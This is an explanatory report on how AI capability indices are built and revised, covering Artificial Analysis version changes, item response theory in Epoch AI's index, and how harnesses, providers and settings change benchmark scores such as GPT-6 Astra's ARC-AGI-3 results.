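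Artificial Analysis said it had been planning and building version 5 of its index for months. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided the field was moving too fast to wait. In the version 4.3 announcement, it said it was bringing forward some of the changes planned for version 5, and that each stood on its own merits.

Later events mostly support this account. Version 5 kept all four of the tests or editions introduced in September and dropped GDPval-AA completely, and its first leader was a Claude model. A benchmark like AA-Briefcase, with thousands of source files, also can't be built quickly. The earlier cut to GDPval-AA's weight was worth only about 0.2 points, though it looks suspicious because Astra had done worse than Sol on that test.

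The reply explains the changes better than their timing. It doesn't establish whether version 4.2 would have come out on 4 September if Astra had scored 66.

Version 4.1.1 probably underrated Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI's index, which uses a different method, gave Astra 166, Fable 5.1 164 and Sol 162. But even a correction that improves the index can be selective, because a flaw that made Astra look slightly too good might have gone unnoticed for months.

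One remedy is for the evaluator to revise on a fixed schedule, perhaps twice a year, announcing the dates in advance and publishing the new weights before testing any new model with them. Current practice is far from this. The version history on the Artificial Analysis methodology page lists nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them starting in September. In August 2025, one version lasted a single day.

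A strict schedule would have drawbacks too. If the next date had been in late October, readers would have spent nearly eight weeks with a ranking that the evaluator already considered out of date. Better models can make tests less useful at any time, and developers who knew the dates could time their launches around them.

A looser rule would keep most of the benefit. The evaluator could correct grading errors at any time but change tests and weights only on the announced dates. For a month or two after each change, it could also score new models on both the old and new versions. In September, readers would then have seen both Astra's tie with Sol on the old version and its lead on the new one. Running two versions would cost more, but they share many tests, which the evaluator would only have to run once. Since October, Artificial Analysis has also published a Progress Index that tracks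 models on one continuous scale. This helps with comparisons over time but doesn't determine when the main index should change.

### Why tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If two models score 94% and 96% on a test with a weight of 10%, the test adds only 0.2 points to the gap between their index scores. Some of the remaining failures may also be mistakes in the answer key. The test still makes up a tenth of the index, which leaves less weight for tests that could tell the models apart.

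Much of the turnover in tests is due to saturation. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed three well-known tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and coding, and the top scores fell from 73 to about 50, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis also dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond in September, both because of saturation.

In January the best model solved 11.5% of the physics problems in CritPt. By October, leading models were solving 30 of the 70 problems every time, and the evaluator left those 30 out of the index. The comparison is a little unfair to the January models, because the problems were revised in the meantime and the October models had a tool for running code.

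Replacing easy tests with hard ones can also greatly change the gaps between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weights model (a model that anyone can download), although its developer had not yet released it. Artificial Analysis put it 12 points behind the leader on version 5, compared with 3 points on version 4.3. The change in tests is a better explanation for the wider gap than a sudden drop in how open models compare, which someone who read only the October announcement might infer. Kimi scored only 34% on the new science test, Terminal-Bench-Science, while Astra scored 63%. The smaller gap may be a better guide for routine work.

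Evaluators also replace tests because developers can train models to do well on them. Public questions can end up in a model's training data by accident. Developers can also deliberately train on many similar tasks, a practice known as benchmaxxing, so that the score rises faster than the model's general ability.

In 2026, the South Korean government used the Artificial Analysis index as part of the second round of a contest to support home-grown AI models. Motif 3, from Motif Technologies, scored 47, the highest of any contestant, but the judges eliminated it in the overall assessment. Seo reports that this set off a public argument about benchmaxxing, or training models to do well on the tests. The elimination doesn't prove that Motif had done this, since the overall assessment also covered other things, but it does show why a government might not want to choose a winner by index score.

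### What private tests protect, and what they hide

The main defence against training on the test is to keep the tasks or the answers private. Artificial Analysis has tripled the weight of such tests since June:

| Version | Private share of the weight | Tests with private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June) | about 20% | AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.2 (September) | 40% | The same, plus AA-Briefcase |
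| 4.3 (September) | 45% | The same, plus AutomationBench-AA |
| 5 (October) | 60% | The same, plus FrontierCode 2.0 |

Part of the increase came from giving more weight to tests that were already private. AA-Omniscience and CritPt together went from 18% of the index in version 4.1 to 25% in version 4.2.

Private tests are harder for outsiders to check. A researcher who can't see the questions can't find errors in the answer key or rerun the test to confirm a score. A buyer can't check whether the tasks resemble the work the model would do. The evaluator wrote two of the private tests itself, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of the current index, so for that share readers have to trust one company to write the questions, run the tests and publish the results.

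As a partial substitute, Artificial Analysis has published a small version of AA-Briefcase and a subset of AA-Omniscience, adjusted so that models score similarly on the public and private questions. It also removed from the private set the 600 questions it had published earlier. Buyers can use the samples to judge what kind of task a test contains, but not to confirm any particular score.

Keeping a test private doesn't fully protect it either. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle keep them, though not the correct answers. A developer can also train on similar tasks of its own, which is hard to call cheating if it makes the model better at real office work.

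The shift to private tests seems right for an index that developers quote in their advertising. Outsiders can't check private tests, but errors in an answer key are likely to affect many models, while training on a public test raises only the scores of the models trained on it.

### Does a higher score mean a better model for me?

People who use an index to choose a model are relying on an argument, usually without spelling it out. Model A has a higher score than model B, so A would be better for my work. For that to follow, four things need to be at least roughly true:

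1. The tests cover the kind of work I do.
2. The weights match how much each kind of work matters to me.
3. A point gained on one test is worth as much to me as a point gained on another.
4. The evaluator ran the models in roughly the way I would.

The index consists mainly of English text, with images in some tests. Artificial Analysis tests speech and other languages separately, so a company that wants a Hindi voice assistant will learn little from the total score. Coverage can also change between versions. In June, τ³-Banking, a relevant test for a bank choosing a customer-service chatbot, had 14% of the weight, but by mid-September it was no longer in the index. Artificial Analysis also runs legal and medical tests that don't count towards the index, and a law firm or hospital would do better to start with those.

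There is no correct set of weights, and many are defensible, including both sets the evaluator has used. It gave its four categories 25% each in January, then 34%, 24%, 24% and 18% in June, and went back to 25% each in October.

The October results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra show how two reasonable buyers could end up with opposite rankings. Their gaps on FrontierCode (46% to 42% for Opus) and Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59% for Astra) cancel out in the index, and Opus also leads on HLE-Diamond, by 68% to 64%. Suppose a software firm cares mostly about code, while a research laboratory cares mostly about scientific computing:

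| Buyer | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench-Science | HLE-Diamond | Opus 5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 60% | 20% | 20% | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| Research laboratory | 20% | 70% | 10% | 57.3 | 58.9 |

Since all three gaps are four points, the order flips as soon as Terminal-Bench-Science gets more than half the weight. (The gaps on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science could also be sampling error.)

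Epoch AI found a similar reversal when it split its index by subject. Lee reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but that Fable scored higher in software engineering, 167 to 164. A software company choosing by the overall ranking would have picked the model that scored lower at software engineering.

Reweighting the tests can't change the order of two models if one scores lower on every test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored lower than Astra on both FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, so no weighting of those two tests would put it ahead. An index is therefore much safer for ruling out models that score lower on every relevant test than for choosing between models with different strengths.

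About a third of Astra's six-point gain over Sol came from declining to answer more often when it didn't know, and another 1.9 points came from Terminal-Bench. The index adds these gains together as if they were interchangeable. For a reference service that answers factual questions from the public, the first could be the most important improvement on the list. A programming team that runs all its code through automated tests might prefer the Terminal-Bench gain and care very little about how often the model declines to answer.

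On AA-Briefcase, the model has no internet access and can't ask questions, whereas an employee using it could clarify the task or send back a poor draft. This may matter for Astra in particular. On GDPval-AA, Astra averaged 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis. These figures suggest, but don't establish, that its lower rating there came from stopping too early. If so, a user could fix part of the problem by telling it to keep going.

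The software around the model, called the harness, can also affect its score. When Artificial Analysis moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, it also switched to a simpler harness that isn't designed for any particular model. That makes the comparison more even, but many buyers will use the developer's own harness, which can produce a very different score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the default harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

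## Indices that estimate a single underlying ability

Suppose Ana scores 60% on a hard mathematics paper and Ben scores 75% on an easy one. The marks alone don't show who is better. But if twenty classmates sat both papers and typically scored 20 points lower on the hard one, Ana's 60% is worth about 80% on the easy paper, which puts her ahead of Ben. A flat adjustment of 20 points fails near the top, though, because 90% on the hard paper can't be worth 110% on the easy one.

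Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, solves both problems. It estimates test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty from the same results, and links the two with an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%.

In the Rasch model, the simplest version of this method, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Estimating ability this way adds little if every language model answers the same questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that case Rasch abilities rank the models exactly as their average scores do. The method is more useful when models have taken different tests, as most have.

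### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), applies the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point.

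Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both:

- WeirdML: 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.368)) = 59%
- ARC-AGI: 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.966)) = 72%

The first three rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two follow from the formula.

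| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |

A model at 150 on the index scores 24 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI than a model at 145, but a model at 165 scores only two points higher than one at 160. WeirdML separates mid-range models less sharply but remains useful over a much wider range of the index.

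### How the fitting works

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, because none of them are known in advance. The data form a large table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and many empty cells. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have an ECI score. A computer searches for values that make the recorded scores likely, and also estimates how noisy each benchmark is.

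Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales some scores. On multiple-choice tests, it sets the score expected from blind guessing to zero. When a known share of a benchmark's questions is faulty, it sets the highest achievable score to 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 questions, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers counts as about 70% (40 ÷ 57). Epoch AI leaves out Elo ratings because they have no fixed range to rescale.

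The formula doesn't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale once used the freezing and boiling points of water. A score of 150 means nothing on its own, and a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

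A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling, because results near either end give little information about how capable it is. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes their average and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition.

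### Missing results and worn-out tests

The formula also works in reverse, which makes it possible to compare models that have no tests in common:

capability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

If one model has only a WeirdML score of 59% and another has only an ARC-AGI score of 72%, both come out at about 150. Their raw scores are 13 points apart, but the index puts them level. (Neither would qualify for a published score with only one result.)

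A fixed-weight average can't include a model with missing results unless someone fills the gaps, and most results are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind ECI, uses a dataset of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper.

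Saturated tests also cause less trouble in the ECI than in a weighted average. A test that every leading model passes has little influence on the leaders' ECI scores but still helps to place weaker and older models. Harder tests can be added without starting a new scale, as long as some models have taken both old and new ones. However, every refit can slightly change the scores of models with no new results.

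This continuity is the main reason to use such an index for long-term trends. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress since 2023, switched from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index had rescored only the newest models.

The Progress Index from Artificial Analysis is also based on item response theory. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page uses it to chart progress over time and to compare countries, as well as open-weights and proprietary models. The page also uses Progress Index thresholds to track changes in the cost per task of reaching a given level of capability. For current rankings of laboratories, it uses the fixed-weight Intelligence Index. That seems sensible, since the newest models have mostly been run on the same tests and buyers can see the weights.

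### Is there really one ability?

ECI describes each model with one number, so it assumes that a model that is better at mathematics will also be better at coding, by an amount that depends on the tests' difficulties and slopes. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true of AI models. They chose a single number because it was the simplest version to try, and they wanted to see how well it worked.

Assuming a single underlying ability works fairly well. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of 17 benchmarks, using the models tested on both. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. If mathematics and coding depended on unrelated abilities, the median for tests of different kinds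 should have been much lower.

Much of that agreement may come from time, however. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so tests that cover several years of models will agree about which are new. Here is an invented example with nine models, ranked from 1 (best) to 9:

| Models released in | Ranks on a coding test | Ranks on a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
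| 2025 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 2024 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The rank correlation is 0.80, higher than Epoch AI's median. But within each year the two tests rank the models in exactly opposite orders, so a single ability score would badly mislead someone choosing between the 2026 models.

Epoch AI makes the same point about its own data. Results for one of the benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. The 0.73 figure is good evidence that a single number can distinguish generations of models, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish between the current leading models.

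A second Epoch AI study, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis to look for what the single number misses. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains. The first component explained about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as would be expected if it reflected a general ability.

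Models scored high on the second component if they were good at office tasks and using a computer but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which is why the component was called "Claudiness". It was statistically borderline, about as large as random data might produce. The analysis also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

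The Rosetta Stone paper separately reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The ECI formula treats a model's deviations from its predicted scores on different tests as unrelated. If Claude models beat their predictions on several computer-use tests at once, those tests partly repeat the same evidence, and the published error bars will be too narrow.

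Other researchers have fitted statistical models that allow for several abilities from the start. *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, analysed how 100 AI models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method used no information about what each benchmark was for, and it found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning. Ten of the benchmarks were safety tests, so the safety result isn't surprising. The other six, which included science and mathematics, gave a single reasoning ability, which lends some support to ECI's assumption.

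The number of abilities an analysis finds depends partly on what the tests cover. Safety was one ability in Ai2's analysis. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted results for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks alone, and needed three factors to explain most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

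The more important question for a buyer is why the scores move together. Epoch AI's Claudiness article describes two possible explanations, which would produce nearly the same benchmark table. One is that a shared underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves all of them. The other is that the skills are separate, but developers have the money and the customers to improve them all at once.

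The two explanations lead to different advice for anyone with unusual work. If there is a shared ability, an archive that wants a model to transcribe eighteenth-century parish registers could put some trust in a high ECI score. If developers have to work on each skill separately, the score is of little use for predicting how well a model will transcribe the registers, unless its developers trained it for that task. The article takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate skills and proposes a better test, which is to see whether general capability predicts scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

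As a partial remedy, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The separate indices are more useful for specialised work, but a model needs only two informative benchmarks in a field to get a score, so one odd result can change that score a lot.

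### How much a lead means

On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5 in first place on ECI and GPT-5.5 Pro in second:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |

Fable 5 led by 0.8 points, but each model's interval is about six points wide. If the two errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that Fable 5 was really ahead would be about 61%. It would rise to 74% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, which is possible because the models share many tests and the same two anchors. Neither probability is high enough to justify announcing a new leader. Epoch AI estimated that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead equals about three weeks of progress.

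Those intervals came from an older method, which refitted the index on 500 resampled versions of the data. Epoch AI has since switched to the Bayesian fit described above. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the change. One advantage of the new method is that it can compare two models directly. Each of its thousands of plausible solutions contains a value for both models, so the share in which one is higher gives the probability that it is ahead, without guessing a correlation.

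Intervals of this kind don't cover the assumptions behind the fit, such as the shape of the curve. On ECI's S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%, but nothing in the scores requires those two improvements to be equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that other curves could fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. The models' order would mostly stay the same. Epoch AI is more confident about distances and says that, in theory, a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about may not rise at the same rate.

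The essay's larger concern is that the range of difficulty a typical benchmark covers may change over the years, because test writers aim for benchmarks that separate the current leading models. Distinguishing this shift from a change in the models when fitting the data requires assuming that every benchmark follows the same type of curve.

The economics paper *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing can matter. Zhu estimated model quality from benchmarks in a similar way, then used it to calculate how fast AI prices were falling at a given level of quality. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for possible contamination (models might have seen the questions in training). The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49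 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure.

An ECI ranking can therefore be reliable when a claim based on the distances between scores is not. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up from 6 to 14 points a year after the first reasoning models depends on those distances being right. The essay suggests that changes in the benchmarks could explain some of that acceleration. This hasn't been demonstrated, but stable rankings can't rule it out.

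### Which results go in

The fit leaves out the empty cells in the table. This is safe only if the reasons for the gaps are unrelated to how the model would have scored, but they are often related. For example, evaluators may run a coding model mainly on coding tests or skip an expensive model on long tests, and developers may publish only their better results.

A hypothetical model might perform at 155 on coding tests and 145 on everything else. Tested evenly, it would score near 150. With only four coding results, it would score about 155, and its interval would not show that the missing tests were the ones it does worse on. That five-point difference is more than six times the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

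Epoch AI reduces the problem by running 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and taking another 32 from outside leaderboards, which generally publish results whether or not they are favorable to the developer. The remaining 14 use developers' own figures. Most of those are older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, on which current models would score near the top, so selective reporting on them should affect older models more than the latest ones.

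Gaps in the data can also distort the difficulty estimates. When a very hard benchmark is new, nearly every model scores close to zero, so few results show where the curve starts to rise. The Rosetta Stone paper warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest tests were probably too high for this reason.

Then there is the choice of setting. A model may have several scores on one benchmark, from different reasoning efforts or from different companies that host it. Epoch AI uses the highest, because it wants to measure the upper end of what each model can do. It makes that choice separately for every benchmark:

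| Setting | Coding test | Science test |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | **70%** | 50% |
| Max effort | 66% | **60%** |

For this invented model, the fit would use 70% and 60%, though neither setting achieved both. Picking the best score also tends to overstate ability, because the highest score is partly luck. If five settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of two percentage points, the highest would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Scores for a model run at only one setting don't have this upward bias.

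This is a reasonable choice for tracking what the best AI can do, and it avoids penalising a model because someone tested it at low effort. But it makes ECI poorly suited to comparisons with price, because no single cost corresponds to the score. The coding result may have come from a cheap setting and the science result from one that cost ten times as much. A buyer with a fixed budget needs scores and costs from the same setting, which Artificial Analysis provides by listing each effort level separately.

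## How the software and settings around a model change its score

A model's score depends on the model version, the reasoning effort, the harness, the provider whose servers run the model, and any limits on time or turns. Many leaderboards name only the model and the effort. Changing the harness or provider can move a score by more than the gap between two leading models, though on coding tests the harness often affects the cost much more than the score.

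### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs to finish each level, compared with the median person who finished it. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as that person.

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave its results with two harnesses.

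The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward any notes a model writes for itself but discards the private reasoning behind each move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's API, the interface other software uses to call its models. One carries the model's reasoning over from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work.

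ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels with each harness. The costs are totals for a whole run:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
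| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra's best score with the adapter was 37 points higher than its best with the Standard harness, and the adapter run cost 28% less. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 62.7% at max effort in the Standard harness.

In the Standard harness, the run without reasoning scored 27 points lower than the run at max effort and cost nearly twice as much ($49,791), though most buyers would expect it to cost less. The likely reason is that a model that plans badly takes more turns, and each turn costs money.

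The harness also changed how much the effort setting mattered. Scores ranged over 45 points in the Standard harness but only three with the adapter. One result is odd, because Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all. Perhaps a model with reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, but the table can't confirm that. Some of the difference may also be luck. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result and doesn't average, so the 1.3 points between the adapter's high and max settings mean very little. (Its policy also caps runs at $10,000, and all twelve of these cost more.)

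### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't belong side by side

In its launch table, which it edited after publication, OpenAI listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

The comparison spread widely without the footnote, including on the technology news site TNW, which corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra's score is still about eight times that of Sol, the older model, so the mixed comparison exaggerated an improvement that was already large.

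In OpenAI's table, switching from Sol to Astra within the Standard harness accounts for 55 points of the 92-point gap, and then switching Astra to the adapter accounts for the other 37. But the size of each step depends on the order. Calculating the effect of changing the harness first would require Sol's score with the adapter on the same private games, and the only comparable figures are for the 25 public games. On those, OpenAI raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by retaining its reasoning and turning on compaction. Readers therefore can't remove the harness's effect by subtracting a fixed number of points from a score.

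OpenAI's July result led to a second faulty comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Those scores came from different harnesses and apparently from different games, since Sol's score was for the public set and the official record that Opus 5 broke was for the private set.

The choice of harness can also decide which model comes first. Here are newer results for three models:

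| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except Fable's 97.7%, which is from ARC Prize's *Results*. That figure is presumably an adapter score, because the other two models' figures listed there are. Fable leads by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails by two with the adapter. The adapter also narrows Gemini's gap to the leader from 31 points to less than three.

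### The argument over a fair harness

ARC Prize had good reason to start with a minimal harness, because it wanted to measure the model's own general ability and a harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had in effect solved part of the familiar game for the model.

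A harness designed for this kind of game can raise scores much further than OpenAI's two settings did. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, so the same model has scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games, depending on the software around it. The last figure is slightly inflated because the team used a higher effort to rerun games with scores below 80 and kept the better result.

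OpenAI objected that the official harness tested its models in conditions its customers rarely meet. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex work that way. Without that earlier reasoning, Sol had to work out the game again before every move. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the history also cut output tokens to about a sixth. Neither feature was built for ARC-AGI-3, and any developer who pays for the API can use both.

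People also disputed whether the common harness treated every company's models alike. According to The Decoder, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older style of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or that contain knowledge of its format, are not allowed. He said general API settings open to all customers are acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported, even though using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

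With Astra's results in September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score from then on, each labelled with its harness. It still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

That was the right decision, because the two scores are useful to different people. A company building a product on Astra should look at the adapter result, since it would have no reason to discard the model's reasoning. A researcher studying how well a model decides what to write down for later learns more from the Standard result. But the Standard harness doesn't fully isolate the model, because a model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more in it than one that happens to take good notes. The adapter's weakness is that a comparison between two companies' models also includes their memory features.

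### Where benchmark setups diverge

Most benchmarks don't come with two labelled results. Epoch AI went through the stages of running a benchmark and looked at how much each could change a score. Some of the effects below are its own measurements, and the API figures come from the developers:

| Stage | What varies | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling | Wording of the instructions, randomness of the output | 74% to 80% for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond |
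| Harness | Tools and instructions | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified |
| Test environment | Virtual machines, web access | Usually small, unless something is broken or the model can find the answers |
| API | Which interface the evaluator calls | Up to 3% for OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified, 23 points for MiniMax on tau-bench |
| Provider | Whose servers run the model | About 80% to below 40% for GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond |

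The variation in the first row is less serious than it looks, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated the test without changing anything. Still, the four widely used sets of testing code had three different default levels of randomness between them and gave the model differently worded instructions.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports a 40-point range in GLM-4.6's scores, read from Epoch AI's chart of 15 providers. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies, or cut answers off before the advertised length. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer, whereas for the scores it publishes on its own site, it normally retries until no errors are left. The range is therefore a fair warning to customers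 whose software would meet the same errors, but it overstates how much a careful evaluator's scores would differ.

Other faults are harder to notice. Epoch AI set the reasoning effort for gpt-oss through a reseller, but the setting didn't reach one provider, Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who tested only one level could easily have missed this. Epoch AI also found that providers served GLM-4.6, a recent model, noticeably worse than established models. These bugs are most common just after a release, when evaluators are under the most pressure to publish quickly.

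### On coding tests, the harness mostly changes the bill

Epoch AI called the harness the biggest influence on results when models work as agents, especially for weaker models. Three studies from 2026 found smaller effects on coding scores.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Shandong University ran five models through three harnesses on nearly 500 software tasks. The success rates of the most elaborate and most minimal harnesses were equivalent to within five percentage points, though the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same setup changed just as many. The cost per task for the same model varied by up to three times between harnesses.

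*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a model works best in its own developer's harness. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same 80 private tasks, each in its developer's harness and in a neutral one. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's (−4.4 to +6.9). The study found no average advantage, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate one.

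The average for Opus hid two large, opposite differences. In Anthropic's harness, it did 9 points worse on 61 tasks from code repositories and 24 points better on 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it. If the new experiment confirms it, the best harness depends on the type of task, and readers can't tell which one to use from an average over mixed tasks.

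In the same study, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a working fix. An evaluator that gives zero for any timeout would count all 22 as failures, while a user watching the screen might have accepted those fixes.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) reports the widest range in token use. It tested two models with three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, and the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way regardless of the model. With OpenCode, for instance, the agents often got stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

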